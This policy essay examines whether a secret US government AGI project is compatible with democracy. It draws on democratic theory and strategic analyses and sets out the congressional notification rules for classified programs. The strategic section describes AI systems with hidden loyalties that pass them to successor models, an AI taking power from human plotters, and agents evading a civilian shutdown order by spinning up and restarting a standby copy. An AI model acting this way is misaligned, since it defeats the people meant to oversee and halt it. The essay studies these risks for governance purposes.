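Some people would exclude the public even from questions that officials could safely discuss, because they think ordinary citizens can't judge them. The political scientist Robert Dahl was worried about this by 1953, when he wrote that it was "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016). In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl examined the main alternative to democracy, which he called guardianship, or rule by a small, qualified elite. Guardians would need technical skill, moral knowledge of the public good and the will to pursue it.

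Moral knowledge is the hardest requirement for AI experts to meet. An engineer may be much better than a voter at estimating the chance that an AI system will escape control, but engineering does not teach anyone how large a chance the country should accept to beat China. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* cites Dahl's point that leaving such decisions to leaders and officials conflicts with political equality.

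Democracies often delegate difficult decisions to experts, for example at central banks, but voters can see what a central bank does and elect people who will change its powers. Delegation becomes guardianship when voters lose the ability to take it back, and under deep secrecy they would not know that they had delegated anything. A defender of experts could argue more persuasively that voters might make a catastrophic mistake about AGI that experts would avoid. This can't be ruled out, but secrecy would also hide the track record that might show the experts deserved such trust.

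Elaine Scarry, a Harvard literary scholar, makes a more radical argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). A conventional war requires a legislature and many soldiers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. A nuclear launch requires only a few people, however many it kills. Scarry calls such weapons "out of ratio" and considers them essentially ungovernable, according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). Publicity alone would not solve this, because citizens who knew everything about the arsenal still could not stop a launch.

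*Bomb Control*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Scarry overlooks long struggles over nuclear weapons inside and around the US government, and gives too little credit to arms control efforts going back to 1946. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren distinguishes between conflicts with democracy that are inherent in nuclear weapons and those that depend on strategy. She says a government could avoid secrecy and excessive concentration of power in the executive, but concludes that no strategy makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy.

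Scarry's argument applies to AGI only where it would let leaders act without the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AGI has many uses besides war. An open AGI project could also produce AI that replaces these people.

### An open law for a classified project

Suppose Congress debates and passes a law called the Larkspur Act. The act states publicly that the government will try to build AGI and that the program will cost $60 billion. It ends the program after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. Everything else about the program is classified.

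Mokrosinska would probably accept the act most readily, as long as a capable committee could check that the program stayed within the law. The public would know that the secret exists, and a legitimate body would have approved it by a proper procedure. Thompson would also have good reason to accept it if the government explained why it needed secrecy and how it decided what to classify. The expiry date would help with the weakness he concedes, because each renewal would let voters reconsider a general judgment in light of what they had learned since.

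Bentham would object to classifying "everything else" without naming a harm in each case. Schoenfeld could support the act, though his defense of the Manhattan Project suggests he would accept less openness in a grave enough emergency.

Sagar would doubt the oversight that followed the vote, because a published total would not show whether the program obeyed its limits, and the committee would learn mainly what the executive chose to tell it. Still, the act would give potential leakers a public standard for judging what they saw. Dahl would be concerned with who decides how much danger to accept. Congress could debate that openly and write the answer into the act, but if it left the decision to Larkspur's directors, it would have appointed guardians in Dahl's sense. Scarry would have grounds to reject the act entirely if the AI gave a few people overwhelming force, since a vote to build it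 would not be consent to each later use.

The expiry date protects the public only if nothing irreversible happens before it. If Larkspur trained an uncontrollable system in its third year, the renewal vote in the fifth would come too late. Mokrosinska acknowledges that declassifying old files offers little chance to repair the damage. Irreversibility weakens her idea of vindication even more, since vindication requires a political community that still exists and is free to say it regrets what happened. The public therefore has to consent before any step that can't be undone. Congress could require a separate vote before Larkspur trained any system above a stated level of capability.

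Schoenfeld's side can also appeal to irreversibility. If China built superintelligence first, its advantage might be permanent, and the United States could not recover the months it had spent on public debate. This reply is serious, but it assumes that China is a close rival and that openness would delay the United States enough to matter.

Philosophy can't establish how much secrecy an AGI project would need. Thompson's dilemma arises only where publicity would defeat a policy, so someone has to find out separately whether disclosing the project's existence, goal, budget or methods would defeat it. The specialists Harris and Harris interviewed expected foreign governments to detect such a project anyway. If they are right, necessity would be a poor reason for hiding its existence from voters.

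## Strategic and scenario analyses of a secret AGI project

Deciding whether secrecy is necessary requires estimating the harm disclosure would do. Several researchers have tried to do this for AGI by making assumptions about how AI will develop and how governments behave, then working out where a large government project would lead. They disagree mainly about whether the greatest danger is that a rival steals the technology, that nobody can control it, or that a few people use it to take power.

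### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines whether the United States should merge its AGI efforts or shut down all but the leading one. It does not assume that a single project would be secret, but many of its findings apply to a secret one.

Davidson and Hadshar first consider how a single project would affect racing. It would end the competition that tempts American companies to neglect safety. They expect only a modest gain, because regulation could also restrain the companies, and because competitors have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But a merger would also signal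 to Beijing that Washington considers AGI decisive, and China might respond by speeding up. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

Security is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it is a more tempting target, and its risk of leaks grows with its staff. Three laboratories of 100 people have 300 potential leakers in total, while a crash program that replaced them might have 1,000. In the discussion under the note, a commenter used invented figures to show how three projects could be less secure than one, even if each is harder to steal from. If thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project and a 33% chance of stealing it from each of three, the chance that at least one of the three loses its model is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. That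 calculation assumes that the three defenses fail independently and that losing any of the models would be equally harmful.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that merging would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would not need to sell its best models to keep customers, and it would be closer to the president. Congress could require it to share its models with private companies or forbid it to lobby, but a powerful project could abandon these policies more easily than a company can escape its competitors. They conclude that merging is "probably net bad", but stress that the question is very unclear.

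Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that people have a less than 10% chance of losing control of AI. Commenters who think this is more likely replied that concentrated human power matters only if humans stay in control. One compared each new AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains safe and unsafe systems. If a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, the world should draw as seldom as possible. If each project carried an independent 5% risk, three projects would carry a combined risk of about 14%.

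Davidson and Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts to find a reliable method of control, and that one responsible laboratory could show the others how to use it. They also thought an uncontrolled system would be more dangerous with no rivals than when surrounded by powerful, well-behaved systems. The dispute depends largely on whether attack is easier than defense. If a single hostile AI could defeat several loyal ones of similar strength, the urn comparison is the better guide. Even then, it favors a single project only if competent people inspect each draw, and secrecy reduces the number of people who can do so.

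### How few people could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), like Aschenbrenner, worry in *AI-enabled coups* that once AI does the work of people who might refuse an order, leaders will no longer need those people. A coup would then need only the cooperation of those who control the AI, perhaps a handful of people.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI that obeys one person instead of the law. Developers could give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until the person it secretly serves needs it. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than its opponents. A secretly loyal AI that helped train its successors could pass the loyalty on, and inspectors who examined only the newest model might not find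 where the loyalty began.

Secrecy would make each of these easier to hide. In the deep version of Larkspur, about thirty officials know the program's purpose, and a plotter would only need to win over or deceive the few who control the model. In the open version, outsiders at least know to ask whose orders the AI will follow. But announcing the program would not by itself reveal a hidden loyalty, and an inspector would still need access to the training records.

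A leader who used AI to seize power might not keep that power. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI when they were least able to use other people to control it. An AI with aims of its own could then take power for itself. The risks of a human coup and an AI takeover are therefore linked, and a project that reduces one may reduce both.

A legislature's legal power to stop the AI could also fail in practice. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyzes by hand a model in which five AI agents run a government's computing infrastructure and civilians have ordered a dangerous program to stop. No agent can defeat the order alone from the starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can. For example, one agent creates a standby copy that the order does not cover, and another restarts it to keep services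 running, each acting within the rules. Sahoo and Shenk ran no experiment and do not estimate how often this would happen, but their model is a good reason for an oversight committee to test a shutdown order against the whole system instead of one agent at a time.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secrecy. He thinks companies may well build AGI within a few years and, by default, will keep it secret for months while using it to automate their research. His argument therefore applies to private laboratories as well as to a government program.

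He argues that a few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most capable AI in the world was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Outside scientists would not know about any mistakes, so they could not correct them. He calls secrecy unsafe for these reasons. He also considers it unethical because, even if the same few people controlled the AI perfectly, they would decide what goals it had and whom it obeyed, and everyone else would have no chance to contest those choices.

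Kokotajlo once thought that openness would be worse than secrecy, since it might intensify the race and reward whoever cut the most corners, but he changed his mind. One strength of his case is that it doesn't assume the insiders are unusually careless or wicked. However, it depends on outsiders finding important errors in time that insiders would miss. Someone who thinks that only a few dozen people in the world can judge such a system will expect less from publication.

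The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and five colleagues, describes an open alternative to a secret project. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The accompanying *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would publish nearly all algorithms, code and documentation while keeping the model weights secure.

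The plan keeps the AI's weights in a database that no human can read directly. Code, prompts and the AI's written reasoning go into a physically separate database, and anyone can request material from it. The plan also limits outgoing data to roughly one megabyte per second, which makes smuggling harder. At that rate a terabyte would take almost twelve days to leave, and a public database would hold a copy of everything sent.

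Publication would help a legislature because frontier AI regulators would otherwise have to rely on company employees for technical advice. Those employees have the latest evidence but also a stake in the decision. If academics and rival companies could study the same evidence, Congress could hear from people whose jobs did not depend on the decision. Courts could judge whether a regulator was punishing a reckless company or a political opponent. A public training record would also make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model.

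The plan compares full transparency with two tighter arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure boundary but can go home, and auditors send out redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors stay on the site and send nothing out. The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that about 67% of new algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The first figure is below 100% partly because some progress consists of large datasets that would still be kept secure. The group says its members are not security experts and invites better estimates.

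Auditors who can report freely from the sealed site of a secret AGI project can also leak, so the strictest security would prevent outsiders from questioning the auditors they depend on. No legislature could exercise meaningful oversight under those conditions. At the plan's opposite extreme, companies would have to publish every result. They might then avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and they would lose the advantage their algorithms now give them over competitors.

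A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, doubts that governments would adopt the plan. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. A narrower system of outside auditing is more likely. The objection is strongest if there is no agreement with China, because the AI Futures Project's case for publishing so much assumes such an agreement.

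### The case for a closed state project

Supporters of a closed government project can point to the faults of the companies that would otherwise build AGI. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a company can train AI without telling any legislator. The AI Futures Project warns that, if companies succeed in building AGI, a tiny group of people could control the only army of superintelligences for some months. Aschenbrenner prefers a government project because a state at least has constitutional limits.

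Publication is also dangerous because once a government releases an efficient training method, no later vote can take it back from a hostile state or a criminal group. Even if most readers of the method were honest, a single malicious one could do great harm if attackers have the advantage. Publishing nuclear weapon designs would not improve nuclear safety, even though more people could look for mistakes. A closed project might also use its lead to test a dangerous system for an extra six months, while an open project's developers would have to worry that competitors were already copying the system.

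Centralization could also make a dangerous project easier to stop. A commenter on the Forethought note observed that opponents would have fewer people to persuade if there were only one project. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

This is a strong case against publishing everything and against leaving superintelligence to private companies. It gives much less support to hiding the project's existence, its budget or the conditions for halting it. The real conflict between security and public scrutiny is over some of the safety evidence, because a full explanation of why a system is safe may reveal how it works.

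### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

Most arguments for secrecy assume a race with China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions that would justify such a race and argues that they also make it extremely dangerous. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

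If so, a nuclear-armed rival would regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centers before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid that danger if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then they would not be racing to build it. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think the project would probably be too large to hide. Rivals might also hold back from attacking because they expected to win the race, but then the United States would have no spare time for safety.

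The American lead disappears if a rival's spies can copy the work, but the rival has more reason to attack if they can't.

The same assumptions raise the risk of losing control of the system. To dominate every other army and AI, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving researchers little time to adapt their methods of controlling it. If the researchers did keep control, whoever commanded the system could overpower Americans as well as foreigners, so the United States might lose its own democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

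Katzke and Futerman write that a racing project would necessarily be built in secret and without public input, though they doubt that anyone could hide it. Both can be true if foreign intelligence services learn more about the project than American voters do. In that case, secrecy would weaken democratic control without preventing a foreign attack. But "necessarily" is too strong, since Congress could openly authorize a fast project and classify only its methods.

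They recommend mutual restraint and model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back earns 10*p* points on average and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore give each country enough confidence to hold back.

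The result depends heavily on the assumption that winning alone is worth 2 points. If a lone winner received 9, restraint would be worthwhile only when *p* was above one half. If a lone winner received more than 10, each country would do better by racing regardless of what the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of a race believe, in effect, that victory would be worth a great deal and that the winner could control what it had built. With any of these payoffs, a secret project makes restraint harder, because a government that might be hiding one gives its rival less reason to believe its promises.

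*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a US national project to reach superintelligence first and use it to control world affairs. It warns of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control, and prefers an internationally coordinated halt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice a bid for AI dominance and sabotage it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists differing views on that claim, including David Abecassis's argument that threats of sabotage would need changes to work as a deterrent.

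Someone who expects AI to bring only gradual military advantages can reject the whole trap argument, because other countries would have time to catch up and no single project would decide the future. But that person would also have to give up the best reason for building AGI quickly and in secret.

### How the answer depends on the odds

Scenarios and strategic models can show how a disaster might happen, for example if a shutdown order misses a backup copy or a promise to pause conflicts with the reason for starting the project. They cannot show how often such things would happen, because no government has built a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project compares predicting the effects of its policies to planning for World War III, and calls its plan mainly a recommendation. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict.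 That result shows what players do under one set of rules, and is only weak evidence about the odds of a real war.

The Larkspur example shows how much depends on the missing odds. Suppose its directors are choosing among three versions of the project. The *hidden* version confines its staff to the site and tells the public nothing. The *announced* version has the same security but publishes its goal, budget and safety rules. The *published* version also releases its methods, but not its weights. If we treat the rough figures in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* as probabilities, the methods have a 14% chance of leaking from either the hidden or the announced version, and a 67% chance from the published one.

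The other numbers are invented. Leaked methods lead to a catastrophe one time in ten. The hidden version has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and a 5% chance that someone uses it to seize power. Full publication lowers these to 7% and 2%, and announcement alone achieves half of each reduction. For simplicity, at most one disaster can happen, and all three are equally bad. The hidden version's total risk is then 1.4% from leaks, 10% from loss of control and 5% from a seizure of power, or 16.4%.

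| Odds assumed | Hidden | Announced | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds above | 16.4% | 13.4% | 15.7% |
| Leaked methods cause a catastrophe one time in five | 17.8% | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| As in the first row, but loss of control is 20% if hidden and 10% if published | 26.4% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

Publishing everything is slightly safer than hiding everything in the first row and clearly more dangerous in the second. In the third, where outside scrutiny prevents more accidents, it is the safest choice. Changing a single guess can change which policy is safest, so people who agree about every mechanism can still reasonably disagree about the policy.

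The disasters may not be equally bad either, and technical expertise can't settle which is worse. One commenter on the Forethought note would prefer almost any human group in control to an AI that nobody controlled. Davidson and Hadshar replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

The announced version does well in the table because it is assumed to gain some scrutiny without losing any security, an assumption that a defender of deep secrecy has most reason to dispute. If announcing the project attracted enough spies to raise the chance of a leak from 14% to 47%, and outsiders learned too little to reduce the other risks, the announced version's total in the first row would be 19.7%, and hiding the project would be safer. If foreign governments would find the site anyway, as Harris and Harris expect, announcing the project would add much less to the risk of theft.

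## What US law requires Congress to be told

No US law specifically requires officials to notify Congress about AGI projects. What they must tell Congress depends on which office runs a project, how that office labels it and where the money comes from. A secret project could therefore be lawful if officials told only the few people the rules require. The rules below are legal requirements, which officials may not always follow.

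### Secret budgets and the duty to publish accounts

The Constitution lets officials draw public money only under an appropriation made by law. It also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of its receipts and spending "from time to time". Congress routinely approves secret budget lines despite their apparent conflict with this requirement. It does so through classified annexes, which set out their amounts and conditions. The yearly intelligence authorization act, for example, refers to a classified schedule for its main sums. Members vote on the public text. Those outside the relevant committees can usually ask to read the secret part in a secure room, but they can't discuss it in open debate.

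The Pentagon's budget is large enough to hide a very expensive project. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. A $50 billion AGI project would take less than 5% of that if spent in one year, or less than 1% a year if spread evenly over five. The project would be harder to hide in the intelligence budget, because the director of national intelligence must publish its total each year unless the president waives the requirement. The national intelligence program received $76.5 billion in 2024, so outsiders would see another $10 billion a year as an increase of about 13%, though they wouldn't learn the reason for it.

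Taxpayers cannot challenge the secrecy of the CIA's budget in court. William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, asked the Treasury for a detailed account of the agency's spending and sued when it refused. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because the secrecy injured him no more than it injured every other taxpayer. The Court did not decide whether the secret budget was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could sue, and took this to suggest that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and, ultimately, to voters.

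That answer works tolerably for the CIA, whose existence is public, but badly for a project that voters have never heard of. Members of Congress can't easily sue either, since in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Court ruled that six legislators couldn't challenge a law they said had weakened their voting power.

### Special access programs at the Pentagon

The Pentagon puts its most sensitive work in special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than ordinary secret or top secret classification does. The main rule, section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, bars the Pentagon from starting such a program until 30 days after it has notified the defense committees. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses, including the two subcommittees on defense spending. More than 150 legislators sit on them, and cleared committee staff normally help them.

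Section 119 also requires two yearly reports. One gives each program's milestones, past costs and expected costs in future years. The other justifies each new program and names any existing programs or technologies that resemble it. This information would help a legislator notice that an "advanced computing" program had no precedent.

The 30-day wait gives the committees time to object but not a veto. The Supreme Court ended legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so members who want to stop a program have to get a law through both houses, usually one that denies the program money. In this case, they would have to persuade colleagues to cut a program without being able to describe it.

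The secretary of defense can narrow the audience further by waiving the requirement to include particular information in a report, if including it "would adversely affect the national security". The secretary must decide this case by case, and must still give the information and the reason for withholding it to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. Counting the subcommittees separately, as section 119 does, that makes twelve posts, though one person may hold more than one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a slightly larger group with access to a waived program, which includes each committee's staff director and a designated security manager, and covers the intelligence committees as well as the defense ones.

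A staff director who reads budgets well may still be unable to tell whether an AI system is safe to train further. With so few people cleared, a committee could not bring in a specialist to check what the Pentagon had told it.

The waiver covers the contents of the reports but does not mention the 30-day rule. Read literally, section 119 requires the Pentagon to notify the full committees before it starts even a waived program, although it doesn't specify how much the notice must reveal. A defense secretary could argue that telling the chairs counts as telling the committees, and it is hard to see who could take that dispute to court.

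The duty to submit yearly reports may have expired. A note in the U.S. Code refers to a 2016 law that ended it after December 31, 2021. The main text of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, as checked on August 12, 2026, still gives the March 1 deadline, so someone who skipped the notes would think the duty was still in force. Unless Congress has revived it in another law, the firmest duty left in section 119 is to notify Congress before a program starts. The committees can still demand yearly figures as a condition of funding a program, and they have good reason to do so.

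Officials might also avoid the special access label by using "alternative compensatory control measures", with which the Pentagon restricts access to some classified work without creating a full special access program. Congress has partly closed this route by requiring similar yearly reports on such work. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, the defense committees also keep access to any classified program they could access when the 2022 defense act became law, and to any that later comes under their jurisdiction. Neither the defense secretary nor the director of national intelligence can withdraw this access, so moving a program to a new category should not hide it from the committees.

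### The looser rule at the Energy Department

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is subject to a similar rule with the same 30-day wait. But the U.S. Code lets the agency's administrator waive the wait itself, again case by case, by informing only the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees.

Harris and Harris concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to own an AGI project. The department's nuclear weapons agency already has guarded sites, cleared staff and supercomputers. If the project went there, the agency's managers could begin it under a looser notice rule than the Pentagon's. The department's civilian science offices are outside that agency. A separate rule, published on GovInfo, applies to special access programs in other "covered" departments and requires the head of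 each department to report to its own oversight committees in Congress.

### Intelligence programs and covert action

If the CIA or the National Security Agency ran the project, the National Security Act would apply. It requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. About 40 legislators sit on the two committees, and their cleared staff usually attend briefings.

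The same act states that agencies don't need the committees' approval to start anything. Agency heads may consider the need to protect sensitive sources and methods when deciding what to share, but they can't refuse to brief the committees just because they call it an unauthorized disclosure. Lawyers could also argue over whether building a general-purpose AI is an "intelligence activity", since most of its uses would lie outside intelligence.

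Covert action has its own procedure, in section 3093 of Title 50, but it mostly would not cover a secret AGI project. A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Training an AI in Nevada doesn't fit that definition, although using the AI to sabotage a Chinese laboratory or sway a foreign election would.

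For such an operation, the president must sign a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding can't authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a US statute. Patell and Guest explain that, by default, the intelligence committees must receive the finding within 48 hours of approval and before the operation begins.

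In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only the Gang of Eight about a finding: the four party leaders of Congress, plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. By custom they attend the briefing without staff. They have no vote on the finding and can't discuss it with their colleagues. After 180 days the president must either inform the full committees or explain again why not. The president may also give no advance notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law doesn't define.

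Patell and Guest argue that these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. That is true of an operation's substance, but not always of its existence. When a president limits a finding to the Gang of Eight, the law requires the president to tell every member of the two intelligence committees that this has happened and to give them a general description of the finding. The other members would then know enough to ask about it. They would get no such notice if the president delayed reporting to anyone in Congress.

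The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities. Congress meant this 1991 exemption to cover operations that a US military commander directs, in connection with present or expected hostilities, where the government intends to acknowledge the wider operation. A 2018 law extended it to clandestine military operations in cyberspace. So if Cyber Command used the project's AI to attack a rival's data center, the president would not need to issue a finding. The Pentagon would instead have to notify the defense committees of a sensitive cyber operation within 48 hours after the attack. Harris and Harris argue that an AGI project would need offensive operations from the first day. The armed forces could carry out many of these online, and Congress would learn of each one too late to object.

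### Ways to start without a new vote

A president who wanted to avoid asking Congress for a new program could first look to money it had already granted. Agencies can *reprogram* funds, which means using them for a different purpose within the same account. Moving money between accounts is a *transfer* and requires permission in law. The annual defense spending act allows transfers up to a ceiling, which was $6 billion in 2024. The money must go to an unforeseen, higher-priority military need and cannot go to anything Congress has refused to fund. At that ceiling, a $50 billion project would use up more than eight years of transfers, so they could fund the start of the project but hardly all of it.

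Starting a project may be enough to secure its later funding, because once a site, a power supply and a few billion dollars' worth of chips exist, the agency is asking Congress to finish a project instead of starting one. The committees expect to approve large shifts of funds and new programs in advance, but since *Chadha* their approval has depended on custom and on their power to cut the next budget. In 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion toward a border barrier over the objections of two House committees.

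A late budget can help Congress, because the stopgap measures that fund agencies in the meantime usually forbid them to start new projects. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), the spending bill for the fiscal year that began on October 1, was still a draft in mid-November.

The CIA has unusual freedom in how it accounts for money. Under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, it can take funds from other agencies, and for confidential or emergency spending the director's signed certificate replaces the ordinary receipts. Richardson challenged this provision. But under the National Security Act, an agency may spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress specifically authorized it, or if the agency has notified the intelligence committees that it is drawing on a reserve or redirecting funds. It can't fund an activity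 for which Congress has denied the money. The CIA's powers would therefore hide an AGI project from auditors better than from the intelligence committees.

The Defense Production Act lets a president compel contracts and allocate scarce goods. These powers could give a president the companies' capacity, but not the money to pay for it. The act doesn't require advance notice to Congress of a priority order, which a company must fill before its other orders.

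How far this power reaches into AI companies is contested. An order for chips or data center space resembles the orders for steel and aircraft parts that the act was written for. It is much less clear that the government could order a laboratory to train a model the laboratory doesn't sell, or to hand over the weights of an existing one. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. The original act of 1950 allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. To take most of the country's AI chips out of the civilian market, the president would also have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

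Supporters of a broad reading of the Defense Production Act can cite its wide definition of national defense and the deference that judges usually show presidents on security. President Biden relied on the act in 2023 to make companies report their largest training runs, a use that critics said went beyond what the act was meant for. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before any court had settled the question. Opponents can cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, partly because Congress had chosen not to give presidents that power. A president who tried to take over a laboratory under the act would probably face the same objection, and the lawsuit would make the project public. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

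### One project under five sets of rules

Suppose the government spends $50 billion over five years on an AGI project. The table compares what officials would have to tell Congress if they ran the project in five different ways, with the same engineers and machines each time.

| How it is run | Who must be told | When | Staff | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access program | The defense committees; if waived, details go only to their chairs and senior minority members | 30 days before the start | Cleared committee staff; if waived, the staff director and a security manager | Congress, by refusing money or passing a law |
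| Energy Department program (nuclear weapons agency) | The same committees, or only their senior members | 30 days before the start, unless the administrator waives the wait | Cleared committee staff; the waiver rule provides only for members | As above |
| Intelligence program | The two intelligence committees | "Currently", including significant plans | Cleared committee staff | As above; the committees' approval is not required |
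| Covert action (covers operations abroad, not the building of the AI) | The intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Before the start, or later "in a timely fashion" | By custom, none for the Gang of Eight | As above, but eight people would have to persuade the rest without telling them why |
| Purchase from a company | The committees that fund the buyer | With the budget request; no extra notice because the product is AGI | Cleared committee staff, if the contract is classified | Congress, as above; the company could refuse, unless the Defense Production Act compels it |

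Officials choose the project's label, which determines how many of the 535 members of Congress will know about it. The number could be more than 150 for an ordinary special access program and as few as eight for an operation abroad. The House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology handle most AI legislation, but none of the first four routes requires notice to them. The members who have spent the most time on AI might therefore be the last to hear of the project.

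The purchase is the easiest of the five to overlook, because it needs no new program. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI capped at $200 million. An AGI contract would be 250 times as large, and a budget line of that size would attract questions even under the label "cloud computing". But the buyer could split the contract across several agencies and years, so each committee would see an ordinary-looking part.

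### Information that is secret from creation

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design of atomic weapons or the production of their fuel is "Restricted Data" as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it stays restricted until an official acts to release it.

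That rule's constitutionality is doubtful. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule violates the freedom of the press.

The act does not cover AI as such, and even a dangerous training method is not data about nuclear weapons. But a model trained on nuclear weapon designs might reproduce them, and the Energy Department could then argue that its weights contain Restricted Data. To classify anything else, officials would need the ordinary classification system under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, which covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The order does not cover a method that a company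 develops with its own money unless the government acquires some control over it, for example by contract.

Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, like the one for nuclear weapons. The best argument for it is that an efficient training method can't be made secret again once it is published. But bomb designs have almost no civilian use, while the methods behind a military AI may also run a customer service chatbot, and researchers in many countries already work on them. A rule broad enough to cover the dangerous methods would make ordinary research a crime until an official approved it, and it would raise the First Amendment question that the *Progressive* case left open. It would also cut Congress off from independent advice, since outside scientists could not lawfully discuss the evidence with legislators.

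### What the newest AI provisions would add

The defense authorization act for 2026 provides for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. Patell and Guest report that its tasks include setting out "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" as part of a strategy for adopting AGI. This gives the defense committees an obvious body to question about AGI. But it is a planning group, and a duty to plan for AGI does not by itself require telling anyone when a project to build it begins.

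Congress usually changes its notification rules in these yearly acts, and that route became harder in 2026. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed the 2027 defense bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. The intelligence committees can also demand information without changing the permanent rules. A statement on GovInfo directs several agencies to describe, by April 30, 2026, the five most harmful items they had caught in the past five years when reviewing manuscripts before publication. A committee could order a report on AGI work in the same way if it suspected such work existed.

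Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill aimed at AI companies, on July 23, 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Congress would receive every such order, along with reports twice a year on how the secretary used the power.

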